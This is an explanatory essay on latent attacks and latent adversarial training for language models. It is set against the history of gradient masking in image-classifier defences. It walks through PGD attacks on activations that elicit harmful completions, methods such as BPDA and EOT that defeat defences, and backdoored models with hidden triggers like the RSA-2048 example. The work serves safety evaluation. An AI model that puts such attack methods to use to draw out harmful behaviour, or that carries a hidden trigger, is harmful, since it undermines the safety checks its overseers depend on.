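# Gradient obfuscation as a false sign of robustness to latent attacks

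## What a latent attack is and what its failure can show

A latent attack searches for a small change to a neural network's activations that makes the network behave badly. Activations are the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, they encode the prompt in the form that the model's later stages use to choose the next word. Safety researchers use latent attacks to test whether a model's safety training holds up under such changes, and they also train models on the changes that the attacks find.

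When a latent attack fails, the model may look robust only because the search algorithm missed a harmful change that existed within the allowed size. Most latent attacks follow gradients, which give, for each activation, the direction in which a tiny change makes the bad behaviour more likely. A model's gradients can be useless to an attack even if the model is no safer. Researchers working on image classifiers encountered this problem years before latent attacks on large language models became common, and they named it gradient masking.

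### The attack step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token (a word or a piece of one) has a vector of numbers that passes up the stack. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, a 2023 Meta model used in much of the early work on latent attacks, each vector has 4,096 components and passes through 32 layers.

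We can split a model at some layer into f, everything below the cut, and g, everything above it, so that the whole model is g(f(x)) for a prompt x. The activations at the cut, h = f(x), form an array with one row per token and one column per component of the residual stream. A latent attack adds an array δ of the same shape to h and runs g on the sum. If the cut comes before the first layer, δ changes only the vectors that represent the input tokens, and the attack is called an embedding attack.

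The attacker also needs a goal and a limit. In a targeted attack the goal is a particular bad completion ỹ, for instance the opening of an answer that the model ought to refuse. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that completion, so a low loss means that the model is likely to produce it. The attack is then:

minimize L(g(h + δ), ỹ) over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

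Here ‖δ‖₂ is the L2 norm, or Euclidean length, of δ, and ε is the perturbation bound, so the permitted perturbations fill a ball of radius ε. An untargeted attack has no ỹ and instead maximizes the loss on the good completion.

The standard algorithm is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from some δ₀ in the ball, often zero or a random point.
2. Run g on h + δₖ and compute the loss on ỹ.
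3. Compute the gradient ∇L of that loss with respect to δₖ and take a step of size η against it: uₖ = δₖ − η∇L.
4. If uₖ has left the ball, shrink it back to the surface: δₖ₊₁ = uₖ · min(1, ε/‖uₖ‖₂).
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps and keep the perturbation with the lowest loss.

If ε = 6 and a step brings the perturbation to length 9, the attack scales it down by a third, to length 6, and keeps its direction. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

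Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) use a typical configuration in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They perturb the residual stream only at the prompt's token positions, not the completion's. They attack four layers at once, spaced roughly evenly through the network (layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 in their jailbreak experiments on Llama 2), and give each layer its own ε, chosen by trying a range of values. ε has no natural unit, so the same value can be a small perturbation at one layer and a large one at another. If ε limits each token's vector separately rather than the whole array, the total permitted length of the perturbation grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a longer prompt gives the attacker more room.

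### Latent adversarial training and the safety margin

Latent adversarial training (LAT) puts the attack inside a training loop. Write θ for the model's weights, yᵢ for the good completion of prompt xᵢ (a refusal, say) and ỹᵢ for the bad one. The objective has two levels:

inner: find the δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε that minimizes L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ)

outer: choose θ to minimize Σᵢ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

In each round the trainer holds the weights fixed and runs PGD to get δᵢ, then holds δᵢ fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model gives the good completion despite the perturbation. The inner line refers to the most harmful perturbation in the ball, but the trainer has only the one that PGD returned.

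Safety researchers wanted latent attacks because testers who can only write prompts cannot trigger some failures. Hubinger (2019) gives an example in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, crediting it to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In the example, a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. Testers cannot write that input, but somebody may publish the factors after the model is in use.

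Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task so that it only has to describe a bad situation, not produce it in full. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input and reports two conditions that Christiano set for the scheme. It must still be feasible for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and the adversary must be able to find a bad one easily whenever one exists. Gradient masking violates the second condition, and a log of failed attacks can't reveal this because it looks the same whether or not a bad pseudo-input exists.

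Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, turned the relaxed adversary into a procedure on activations. A "Surgeon" edits the internal state of an "Agent", and the trainer then updates the Agent to behave well despite the edits. In the RSA-2048 case, the Surgeon can succeed without the factors by finding the internal change that they would cause. Jermyn recognized that an unrestricted Surgeon succeeds trivially, since strong enough edits near the output layer can force the Agent to produce any word. He therefore proposed keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. The ε-ball in current work serves the same purpose as that cap, but researchers took it from adversarial training, the practice of training a model on perturbed inputs, where a bound on the norm of the perturbation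 was already standard.

Training on perturbed activations also predates Jermyn's post. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, who used the method on image classifiers. Casper and colleagues applied it to safety, using latent perturbations to prepare models for problems that developers have failed to foresee. They state that resistance to latent perturbations is not their final goal, and that the threat they have in mind is not an attacker with access to the activations. On image classification, latent adversarial training improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to unfamiliar attacks by 68% more than adversarial training on inputs did. On text classification, the advantage was about 1%. In some configurations, both methods made a language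 model more susceptible to a trojan, a hidden trigger that the experimenters had planted.

The best early evidence for the motive came from Sheshadri and colleagues. They took five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors (another name for trojans) and fine-tuned them without using the triggers. With the trigger present, one model's responses scored −12.9 for harmlessness before any repair, −8.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.7 after the same fine-tuning with LAT. LAT thus had a large effect on a failure that the training inputs never elicited, but the test measured only behaviour on text. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* that researchers working on LAT still judge their models mostly by their responses to prompts and leave their robustness to latent perturbations largely unmeasured.

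In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) compared the approach with construction. Engineers often design a building to carry about five times its maximum expected load. By analogy, a model that withstands interference with its activations would have a safety margin against anything a prompt could do to it.

A failed latent attack demonstrates the hoped-for factor of safety only if the directions it tested include the worst one, or something close to it. The floor in the analogy is a simpler case, because a load is close to a single quantity and a floor that has carried five tonnes will carry one. A perturbation to a 50-token prompt in Llama 2 7B has about 200,000 components at each layer, and a test applies only the directions that the optimizer found.

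### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

A claim of latent robustness covers every perturbation in the ball. An attack returns one of them. To compare the two, let J(δ) measure how bad the model's behaviour is under δ. For an untargeted attack J is the loss on the good completion; for a targeted attack it is the log-probability of the bad one, which is just the attack's loss with the sign reversed. If δ̂ is the perturbation that the attack found, then

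J(δ̂) ≤ max J(δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

and the difference between the two sides is the optimizer gap. An attack result is thus a lower bound on the worst case. The evaluator can measure the left side and, except where somebody can prove a limit on the right side, has no way to read off the gap.

Suppose an attack raises the probability of a harmful completion to 0.001 on each of two models. The worst perturbation in the ball would raise it to 0.0012 on the first model and 0.9 on the second, so the attack falls short of the worst case by about 0.2 natural-log units on the first and 6.8 on the second. The evaluator sees 0.001 both times. Running the attack for longer may raise the probability, but if it doesn't, the evaluator still cannot tell which model is which.

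A successful latent attack disproves a claim of robustness, however the attacker found the perturbation and however poor the gradients were. Anyone with the weights can add the same perturbation to the activations and confirm that it produces the bad behaviour. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry for image defences, where an attacker needs only one attack that works and a defender has to show that none can. The perturbation must produce the bad behaviour itself, so a low loss on a stock opening phrase is not enough if the model refuses in the next sentence. Failure of a targeted attack is also limited evidence of robustness, because a model that resists one chosen completion may still be steerable to a different harmful one.

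The success rate of one kind of attack is only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, and results from Gu and colleagues show how loose that bound can be. They took 100 harmful requests, added a random vector to the activations of one layer at a time, and had another language model judge the responses. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmful answers to 18% of the requests with no perturbation. With random vectors, the success rate at the most vulnerable layer was 42%, 56% and 65% for three random seeds, although the model's weights were the same each time. When the researchers replaced the random vector with one computed from a single gradient step, the rate at the most vulnerable layer rose to 82%. On the base version of the model, before its safety training, random vectors succeeded more often than the gradient step, at 69% compared with 64%.

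### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

An optimizer gap can have ordinary causes. The attacker may have taken too few steps, picked a poor step size, or aimed at a completion that the model would rarely produce in any context. A more careful run of the same attack fixes these problems.

Gradient masking, the harder case, is any condition in which a model's gradients do not lead an attack to harmful perturbations that exist. The loss may be nearly flat around the starting point, leaving PGD with almost no gradient to follow, or its slope may lead to a shallow local minimum far from the harmful region. Masking therefore depends on both the model and the attack, since a gradient that is useless at δ = 0 may be informative at another starting point in the same ball.

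Athalye and colleagues reserve the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking caused by the defence's design. For example, placing a filter with no usable derivative in front of a classifier makes any gradient attack difficult, whatever the weights. They contrast this with defences in which training produced misleading gradients in an otherwise ordinary network.

LAT adds no filter or randomness to the model. It changes the weights but keeps the same differentiable layers. If LAT does conceal bad perturbations, it does so through the learned weights, which is "gradient obfuscation" only in a loose sense. An attacker then cannot replace a badly behaved component with a smoother one, because no single component is at fault.

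The training objective allows this because the outer loss falls whether the harmful perturbations disappear from the ball or remain there and PGD stops finding them. A commenter on Jermyn's post raised this worry, asking why such training would not make the Agent's internals "more encrypted". Whether LAT has had that effect on real models is disputed.

### Activations that no prompt produces

Even with a perfect optimizer, a witness may prove that the model is not latently robust without corresponding to anything a user could bring about. The ball contains every perturbation up to length ε, but in use the model only computes activations that come from text. There are finitely many token sequences of a given length, so the activations they can produce at a layer are isolated points in a continuous space, and no prompt can reach most points in the ball.

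Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs cannot induce every latent state, but they consider this an advantage because the extra freedom might make up for inputs that developers never think of. To limit that freedom, they clip the perturbed activations after each attack to the range of the unperturbed activations in the same batch. Gu and colleagues rescale each perturbation to the mean and spread of the activation it is added to, and report that outputs can degenerate without this step. Neither precaution ensures that a real input could produce the resulting state. If the mean and spread are computed over the components of the vector, as the formula suggests, the rescaled perturbation is exactly as long as the activation. That is a large perturbation, and the high success rates should be interpreted with its size in mind.

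A model could also be robust at every point in the ε-ball, with no optimizer gap, and still fail on a real input. Another commenter on Jermyn's post imagined an Agent with a single activation that is normally tiny but becomes enormous when the Agent sees the factors of RSA-2048. A Surgeon limited to small changes cannot make that activation enormous directly. It would have to find many small changes further down that combine to do so, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The L2 bound in current use reduces the problem because an attacker can apply all of ε to one component, but a trigger that moves the component by more than ε is still out of range.

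How well latent robustness predicts robustness to prompt attacks must therefore be tested empirically. Casper announced in a 2024 talk that he and collaborators would test whether resistance to latent and fine-tuning attacks predicts resistance to input attacks that are hard to foresee. A later talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025), reports that attacks on weights and activations elicit harmful capabilities better than prompt attacks do. This supports using them as a demanding test, but it does not determine the right ε. A small bound excludes changes that real text can cause, while a large one allows so many artificial states that the attacker always succeeds. An evaluator can at least compare ε with the distances between the activations of real prompts at the same layer. Without that comparison, a reported bound is hard to interpret.

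## How image defences came to hide their gradients

An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier choose the wrong class. To find one, an attacker tries to raise the loss L on the correct class y by changing pixels, much as an untargeted latent attack does by changing activations. Image researchers usually measure the change δ in the L∞ norm, so the limit ε applies to each pixel value separately. A common limit is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

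Researchers report a classifier's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. The published figure is an upper limit on the true value.

The cheapest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(F(x), y))

F is the classifier and x is the image. The attack moves every pixel value up or down by the full ε, using the gradient at x to choose the direction that should raise the loss. PGD takes many smaller steps of the same kind.

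### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues introduced defensive distillation in 2016. The defender trains one classifier and then trains another to reproduce its output probabilities. A classifier computes a score zᵢ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1. In defensive distillation, the defender trains with a high T, then resets T to 1 before deploying the classifier. The classifier has learned to produce scores that give sensible probabilities when divided by the high T, so without that division they are too large by that factor.

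Suppose T = 100 and the correct class leads the runner-up by 2 after the scores are divided by T. In use, without the division, it leads by 200, and the runner-up's probability is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is pᵢ for each wrong class and p_y − 1 for the correct one, so every entry is zero and FGSM has no direction to follow. But multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change which class has the highest score, so the change of temperature cannot remove an adversarial example.

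Carlini and Wagner defeated the distillation defence in papers of 2016 and 2017. An attacker can get a usable gradient by computing the loss from the scores before the softmax. As *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) summarizes the result, distillation protected classifiers from FGSM and an iterated version of it, but not from more general optimization attacks.

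### Gradients broken by design

Two years later the same error was common among defences that had passed peer review. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defence papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially, keeping to the perturbation bound that each paper had set. They sorted the defences by how the gradient failed and showed how to overcome each kind of failure.

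A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined where a digit flips.

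The remedy is backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence when computing the output, but substitutes a smooth function for the troublesome part when computing the gradient. Many defences have the form F(q(x)), where q is a filter that cleans up the picture and changes it little. Since q(x) ≈ x, the attacker can treat the derivative of q as 1:

∇ₓF(q(x)) at x₀ ≈ ∇ₓF(x) at q(x₀)

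Thermometer encoding represents x with l digits, the k-th of which is 1 when x > k/l. Athalye and colleagues computed gradients through a smooth substitute, min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1). This makes each attack step slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. When they also used the substitute to compute the output, the attack became far weaker or useless on the defences where they tried it.

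Randomized defences produce stochastic gradients. Xie and colleagues resized each picture to a random size and padded it at random before classification. A gradient computed for one size and position may be no help with the next. Here the attacker averages over the randomness, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). If t is a random transformation, then

∇ₓE[L(F(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓL(F(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(F(tᵢ(x)), y)

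where t₁ to t_k are k random draws, fresh at every step. Xie and colleagues had attacked their own defence with a small fixed set of random patterns and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Averaging over the full range brought accuracy to zero, even under a rule that counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. For another randomized defence, which drops activations at random, ten draws per step were enough.

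Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that run a network in a loop, with each output serving as the next input. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the passes, so after 100 passes a factor of 0.9 per pass shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 enlarges it about 14,000 times. Before classifying a picture, Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses such a loop to search for a similar one that a generator network can produce.

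The attacker can get around this with a change of variables, writing the picture as x = h(z). The function h must be differentiable, and the loop must leave its outputs unchanged, so that q(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then take the gradient of F(h(z)) with respect to z without going through the loop. For Defense-GAN the natural choice of h is the generator G, and Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the pictures G can produce. These would defeat the defence if its search were perfect, but the real search is inexact and alters them. The researchers therefore attacked the actual defence with BPDA and succeeded on 45% of pictures, which is the partial defeat in their count.

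The table compares accuracy in the defenders' own tests with accuracy under the new attacks, all with ε = 0.031. BPDA defeated PixelDefend, another looped defence, which moves a picture towards a more probable one nearby. The figures for random resizing cover only pictures that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Defence | Pictures | Gradient problem | Defenders' own test | New attack |
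|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | None found | 45.8% | 47% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger and harder one.

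The count of seven is somewhat loose. One of the seven papers, by Ma and colleagues, proposed a measure for detecting adversarial examples rather than a defence as such. Athalye and colleagues beat it with high-confidence adversarial examples made on the unprotected classifier, without having to repair any gradient. They also counted a defeat as "complete" when the defence kept up to 9% accuracy. Neither point changes the general finding much.

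The result for thermometer encoding with adversarial training is the most relevant to latent adversarial training. Buckman and colleagues trained the classifier against a seven-step attack designed for the encoding. Its accuracy was 80% against that attack but 30% under BPDA, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the attack used in training. A classifier trained against a multi-step attack can thus appear highly robust to it mostly because the attack's gradients are poor.

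### The defence that survived

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) introduced adversarial training with PGD in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained their CIFAR-10 classifier against a seven-step attack from a random starting point and measured 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% under their own attacks, which therefore did no better than the original test.

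They gave two reasons for judging that this defence did not obfuscate its gradients. Their optimization attacks succeeded on some of the pictures, and the original evaluation had already checked for every warning sign they list, such as a one-step attack that beats a multi-step one. This evidence shows that no symptoms were found, but it does not show how far the attacks fell short of the worst case.

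For very small networks, an exact solver can check how often an attack misses adversarial examples. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a small classifier with PGD on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The classifier kept 97.66% accuracy under a PGD attack with ε = 0.1, and an exact solver proved that 96.7% of the pictures had no adversarial example within that bound. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples on at most about 1% of pictures. They had trained the classifier for ε = 0.3, but the solver could not handle that bound in reasonable time, nor could it handle any network for harder pictures.

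### Gradients broken by training

Adversarial training can produce masked gradients if the attack in its inner loop is weak. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported an early sign of this in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM examples, and it correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 86% to 89% of attacked ones. Because accuracy was higher under attack, FGSM was not finding the worst perturbations. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and the classifier had learned to recover the label from the perturbation. They called this label leaking and recommended one-step attacks that do not use the correct label.

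Such attacks turned out to have a deeper problem, which Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, described. Write δ₁ for the perturbation that a one-step attack returns. Training minimizes L(F(x + δ₁), y), and a flexible network can make this small in two ways:

robust solution: L(F(x + δ₁), y) ≈ max L(F(x + δ), y) ≈ 0

degenerate solution: L(F(x + δ₁), y) ≪ max L(F(x + δ), y)

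with each maximum taken over all δ in the ball. In the degenerate solution the network still fails badly somewhere in the ball, but the one-step attack no longer goes there.

A small ripple in the loss can hide a failure from FGSM. Suppose the classifier fails when one pixel becomes brighter by ε. FGSM finds this failure as long as the loss slopes upward in that direction at the original picture. If training adds a ripple that reverses the slope there, FGSM darkens the pixel instead. The training loss falls, but the classifier still fails when the pixel is brighter by ε.

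Tramèr and colleagues found this in a large ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, that Kurakin and colleagues had trained against a one-step attack with ε = 16/256. The attack caused errors on 26.6% of pictures, compared with 69.6% for the ordinary version of the network. Adding a random step before the gradient step, within the same total bound, raised errors on the trained network to 64.8%, while two gradient steps raised them to 58.3%. A random direction was therefore a better first step than the gradient at the original picture, whereas on the ordinary network the gradient was better.

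The trained network's gradient was larger on average than the ordinary network's, at 0.17 compared with 0.10, but it pointed the wrong way. The average cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

Attacks transferred between networks gave further evidence. Perturbations computed on Inception v4, an undefended network, caused errors on 36.3% of images when applied to the adversarially trained network, compared with 26.6% for perturbations computed from the trained network's own gradients. In the other direction, one-step perturbations computed on the trained network fooled Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those from the ordinary Inception v3. The trained network's gradients now produced weak one-step perturbations, which were easier to resist even for networks without adversarial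 training, so the network had not simply become good at resisting strong ones.

Their proposed repair, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the perturbations from other networks with fixed weights, so the network being trained cannot weaken those perturbations. This lowered the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34% and made the gradients more informative. But reducing the masking did not make the network robust. Its error rates under multi-step attacks with full access to the weights stayed close to their old level.

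### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues later observed the failure developing during training and named it catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, they trained a classifier against FGSM starting from the unperturbed image. It classified 85.18% of clean images correctly, but 0.00% under PGD. Starting FGSM from a random point in the ball left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 85.32%, and raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%. Training against seven-step PGD gave 50.69% accuracy under PGD.

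The change happens within one or two epochs (passes through the training data). *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a classifier that became robust over roughly the first 22 epochs, when FGSM was nearly as strong as PGD against it. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tracked only FGSM would have concluded that the classifier had become more robust.

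The table below shows how much the two measurements can differ. Every network in it was adversarially trained. Tramèr and colleagues reported error rates, which are converted to accuracies here.

| Network and data | Attack used in training | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ImageNet | One-step | 73.4% | 41.7% (2 steps) |
| Small network, MNIST | One-step with random start | Over 90% | 18.0% (20 steps) |
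| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, before the collapse | FGSM | 43.5% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, after the collapse | FGSM | 86.7% | 0.0% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 56.1% | 45.8% (20 steps) |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to a loss of local linearity. If the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball, the loss is linear there, and FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation by moving to the corner given by the signs of the gradient. They measured local linearity as the cosine between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point x + η in the ball. The cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at x gave almost no information about the gradient nearby.

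The cause was visible in a toy network with one layer and four filters. One filter turned into an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and it grew much stronger than the rest. Setting it to zero brought the cosine back up from 0.08 to 0.71. A search for responsible filters in deep networks did not identify any, so an attacker has no obvious part to replace.

Wong and colleagues explained the success of random starts differently. FGSM from the unperturbed picture moves almost every pixel by exactly ε, so they suspected that the classifier learned to resist only those extreme values and that random starts added variety. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD while forcing each perturbation to a corner of the ball. Accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety did not explain the benefit. They argued that a random start helps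 because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. When they stopped both training runs early, FGSM with a slightly smaller step and no randomness did about as well as FGSM with a random start, at 45.35% compared with 45.60%.

If that explanation is right, a random start should only postpone the failure. In their experiments, it raised the largest ε at which one-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero again. Later fixes have a similar record. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) added stronger noise, stopped clipping the result back into the ball, and reported that catastrophic overfitting no longer occurred. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that it still occurs with that method when ε is large enough. *SORA*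 (2026) treats the problem as unsolved and describes it as more common in single-step training but not exclusive to it.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's fix, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients at x and x + η point in different directions. It penalizes the masking directly and does not change the attack. One-step training with this penalty did not collapse even at ε = 32/255, though it took about three times as long. A precaution that takes less compute is to test the model during training with a different attack from the one used to train it. Wong and colleagues found that running a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images after each epoch was enough to detect the collapse.

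### What a multi-step attack in training does and does not fix

A one-step attack uses the gradient at only one point per image, so a network can defeat it by having a misleading gradient at that point. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, and a random start changes its path each time the image appears in training. To defeat PGD in the same way, the network would need misleading gradients along many paths, so becoming robust may be an easier way to lower the training loss.

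Danskin's theorem gives a further, mathematical reason to want a strong inner attack. The theorem covers functions defined as a maximum, such as the worst loss in the ball. Under certain smoothness conditions, a trainer can find the weight change that lowers this worst-case loss by computing the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation. If the attack returns a weaker perturbation, a training step lowers the loss there but may not lower the worst-case loss. Madry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not meet the theorem's conditions and that PGD finds only approximate maxima. They rely on experiments to show that the method works anyway.

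In their main experiment, they ran PGD on several pictures, using 100,000 random starting points for each. The runs ended at many different perturbations, nearly perpendicular to one another, but the final losses were close together and had no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" acknowledges that its evidence rules out only maxima that PGD finds easily, not isolated ones with much higher loss. The number of random starts is tiny compared with the 2³⁰⁷² corners of the ball around a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 pixel values.

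More steps have not always been enough in practice either. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, training against two-step PGD also ended in catastrophic overfitting, although at larger bounds than FGSM. At bounds up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10, all the methods they compared, including FGSM, did about equally well. The number of steps needed thus depends on the size of the bound and how much the loss curves within it. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, built a defence on multi-step PGD training and scaled it to ImageNet with 53 machines. Wong and colleagues list it among the defences that stronger attacks later defeated.

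*On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) goes further and claims that multi-step training still suffers from the degenerate solution. If so, the effect on standard PGD training at the usual bounds is far smaller than the collapse under FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite a 2020 re-evaluation by Croce and Hein, who attacked most of the recently published defences and found that standard PGD training was still the most robust, apart from versions with extra unlabelled data. Latent adversarial training also normally uses PGD, so it avoids the crudest version of the problem. Whether its few steps are enough depends on the size of the ball and the shape of the loss at the hidden layers, so it cannot be inferred from results on pixels.

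### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

By 2024, remedies for masked gradients had existed for six years, and researchers had published several tests for the problem. That year Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and feeds them to a network together. Classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. The rule is meant to keep any one layer or class from dominating. They reported that, without adversarial training, the defence reached robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

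The defence's original evaluation used AutoAttack, a respected suite of standard attacks. It also found that an attacker who started from a blank picture and optimized for "cat", with no limit on how much the picture could change, produced an image with features of a cat. This suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its designers' published code. The larger models behind the 72% figure were not public. Under AutoAttack, the versions they trained kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. Two existing tests then showed that these numbers were unreliable.

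One plot showed the loss over a two-dimensional slice through the space of images, with one axis pointing towards a known adversarial example. The surface was covered in spikes, which would trap any search that follows the local slope. When the researchers held the random noise constant, most of the spikes disappeared, though a substantial local minimum remained.

Zimmermann and colleagues devised the other, a unit test for attacks. The tester replaces the classifier's final layer with one trained so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. A sound attack should find nearly all of these examples. The code from the original evaluation found them in only 60% of cases, so a failed attack was not strong evidence of robustness.

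Zhang and colleagues then combined known techniques into a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD with 500 steps did better than AutoAttack, reducing accuracy to 54.0%. They then replaced CrossMax with a simple average, computed the perturbations on that version, and applied them to the real defence, which left 32.6% accuracy. Averaging gradients over the random noise left 27.5%. More steps, more averaging and a different loss function brought accuracy down to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and 13.8% on CIFAR-100. These figures are approximate because they come from 100 test pictures, but the drop is far larger than the sampling error.

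The cat-like pictures had been misleading evidence of robustness. Robust classifiers often have gradients that look meaningful to people, but so can classifiers that aren't robust, as an earlier defence called ME-Net had shown. An unbounded attack can also make progress over long distances even when small-scale spikes in the loss surface stop a bounded one.

The re-evaluation also contained an error. In the first version of their report, Zhang and three co-authors ran several attacks in sequence and measured each perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of from the original picture. As a result, some perturbations were up to ten times larger than the bound allowed and did not disprove the claim of robustness. Fort found the bug. The corrected attack saves its adversarial examples to disk, and a separate script tests them against the original pictures and the unmodified defence.

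## Why gradient search fails at hidden layers

A language model's ordinary components can make a gradient search fail, even when nothing has been added to break the gradient. A closed gate has zero gradient, a very confident output gives a tiny one, normalization weakens a perturbation of fixed length, and low-precision arithmetic can round a step away. An attack can also fail despite minimizing its loss perfectly, if that loss is a poor measure of the bad behaviour.

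### Flat regions

Suppose that a single gate inside a model controls the bad behaviour:

harm score = 10 · ReLU(u·h − 3) − 5

ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The vector u has length 1, and u·h is the component of the activation vector h along u. The model behaves badly when the score is positive. For the prompt under test, u·h = 0, so the score is −5.

The score turns positive when u·h passes 3.5, so the nearest bad state is 3.5 away. The model is therefore robust at ε = 2 but vulnerable at ε = 5, where an attacker can raise u·h to 5 and the score to 15. PGD starting from zero finds no attack in either case. The gate is closed at the start, so the gradient is exactly zero and the perturbation stays at zero however many steps PGD takes.

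Random starts don't help. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 2 7B's residual stream, a random perturbation of length 5 has a component along u that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 5/√4096, or about 0.08. The gate opens at 3, about 38 standard deviations from zero. The chance that one random start reaches it is below 10⁻³⁹⁰, so even a thousand restarts would almost certainly all miss it.

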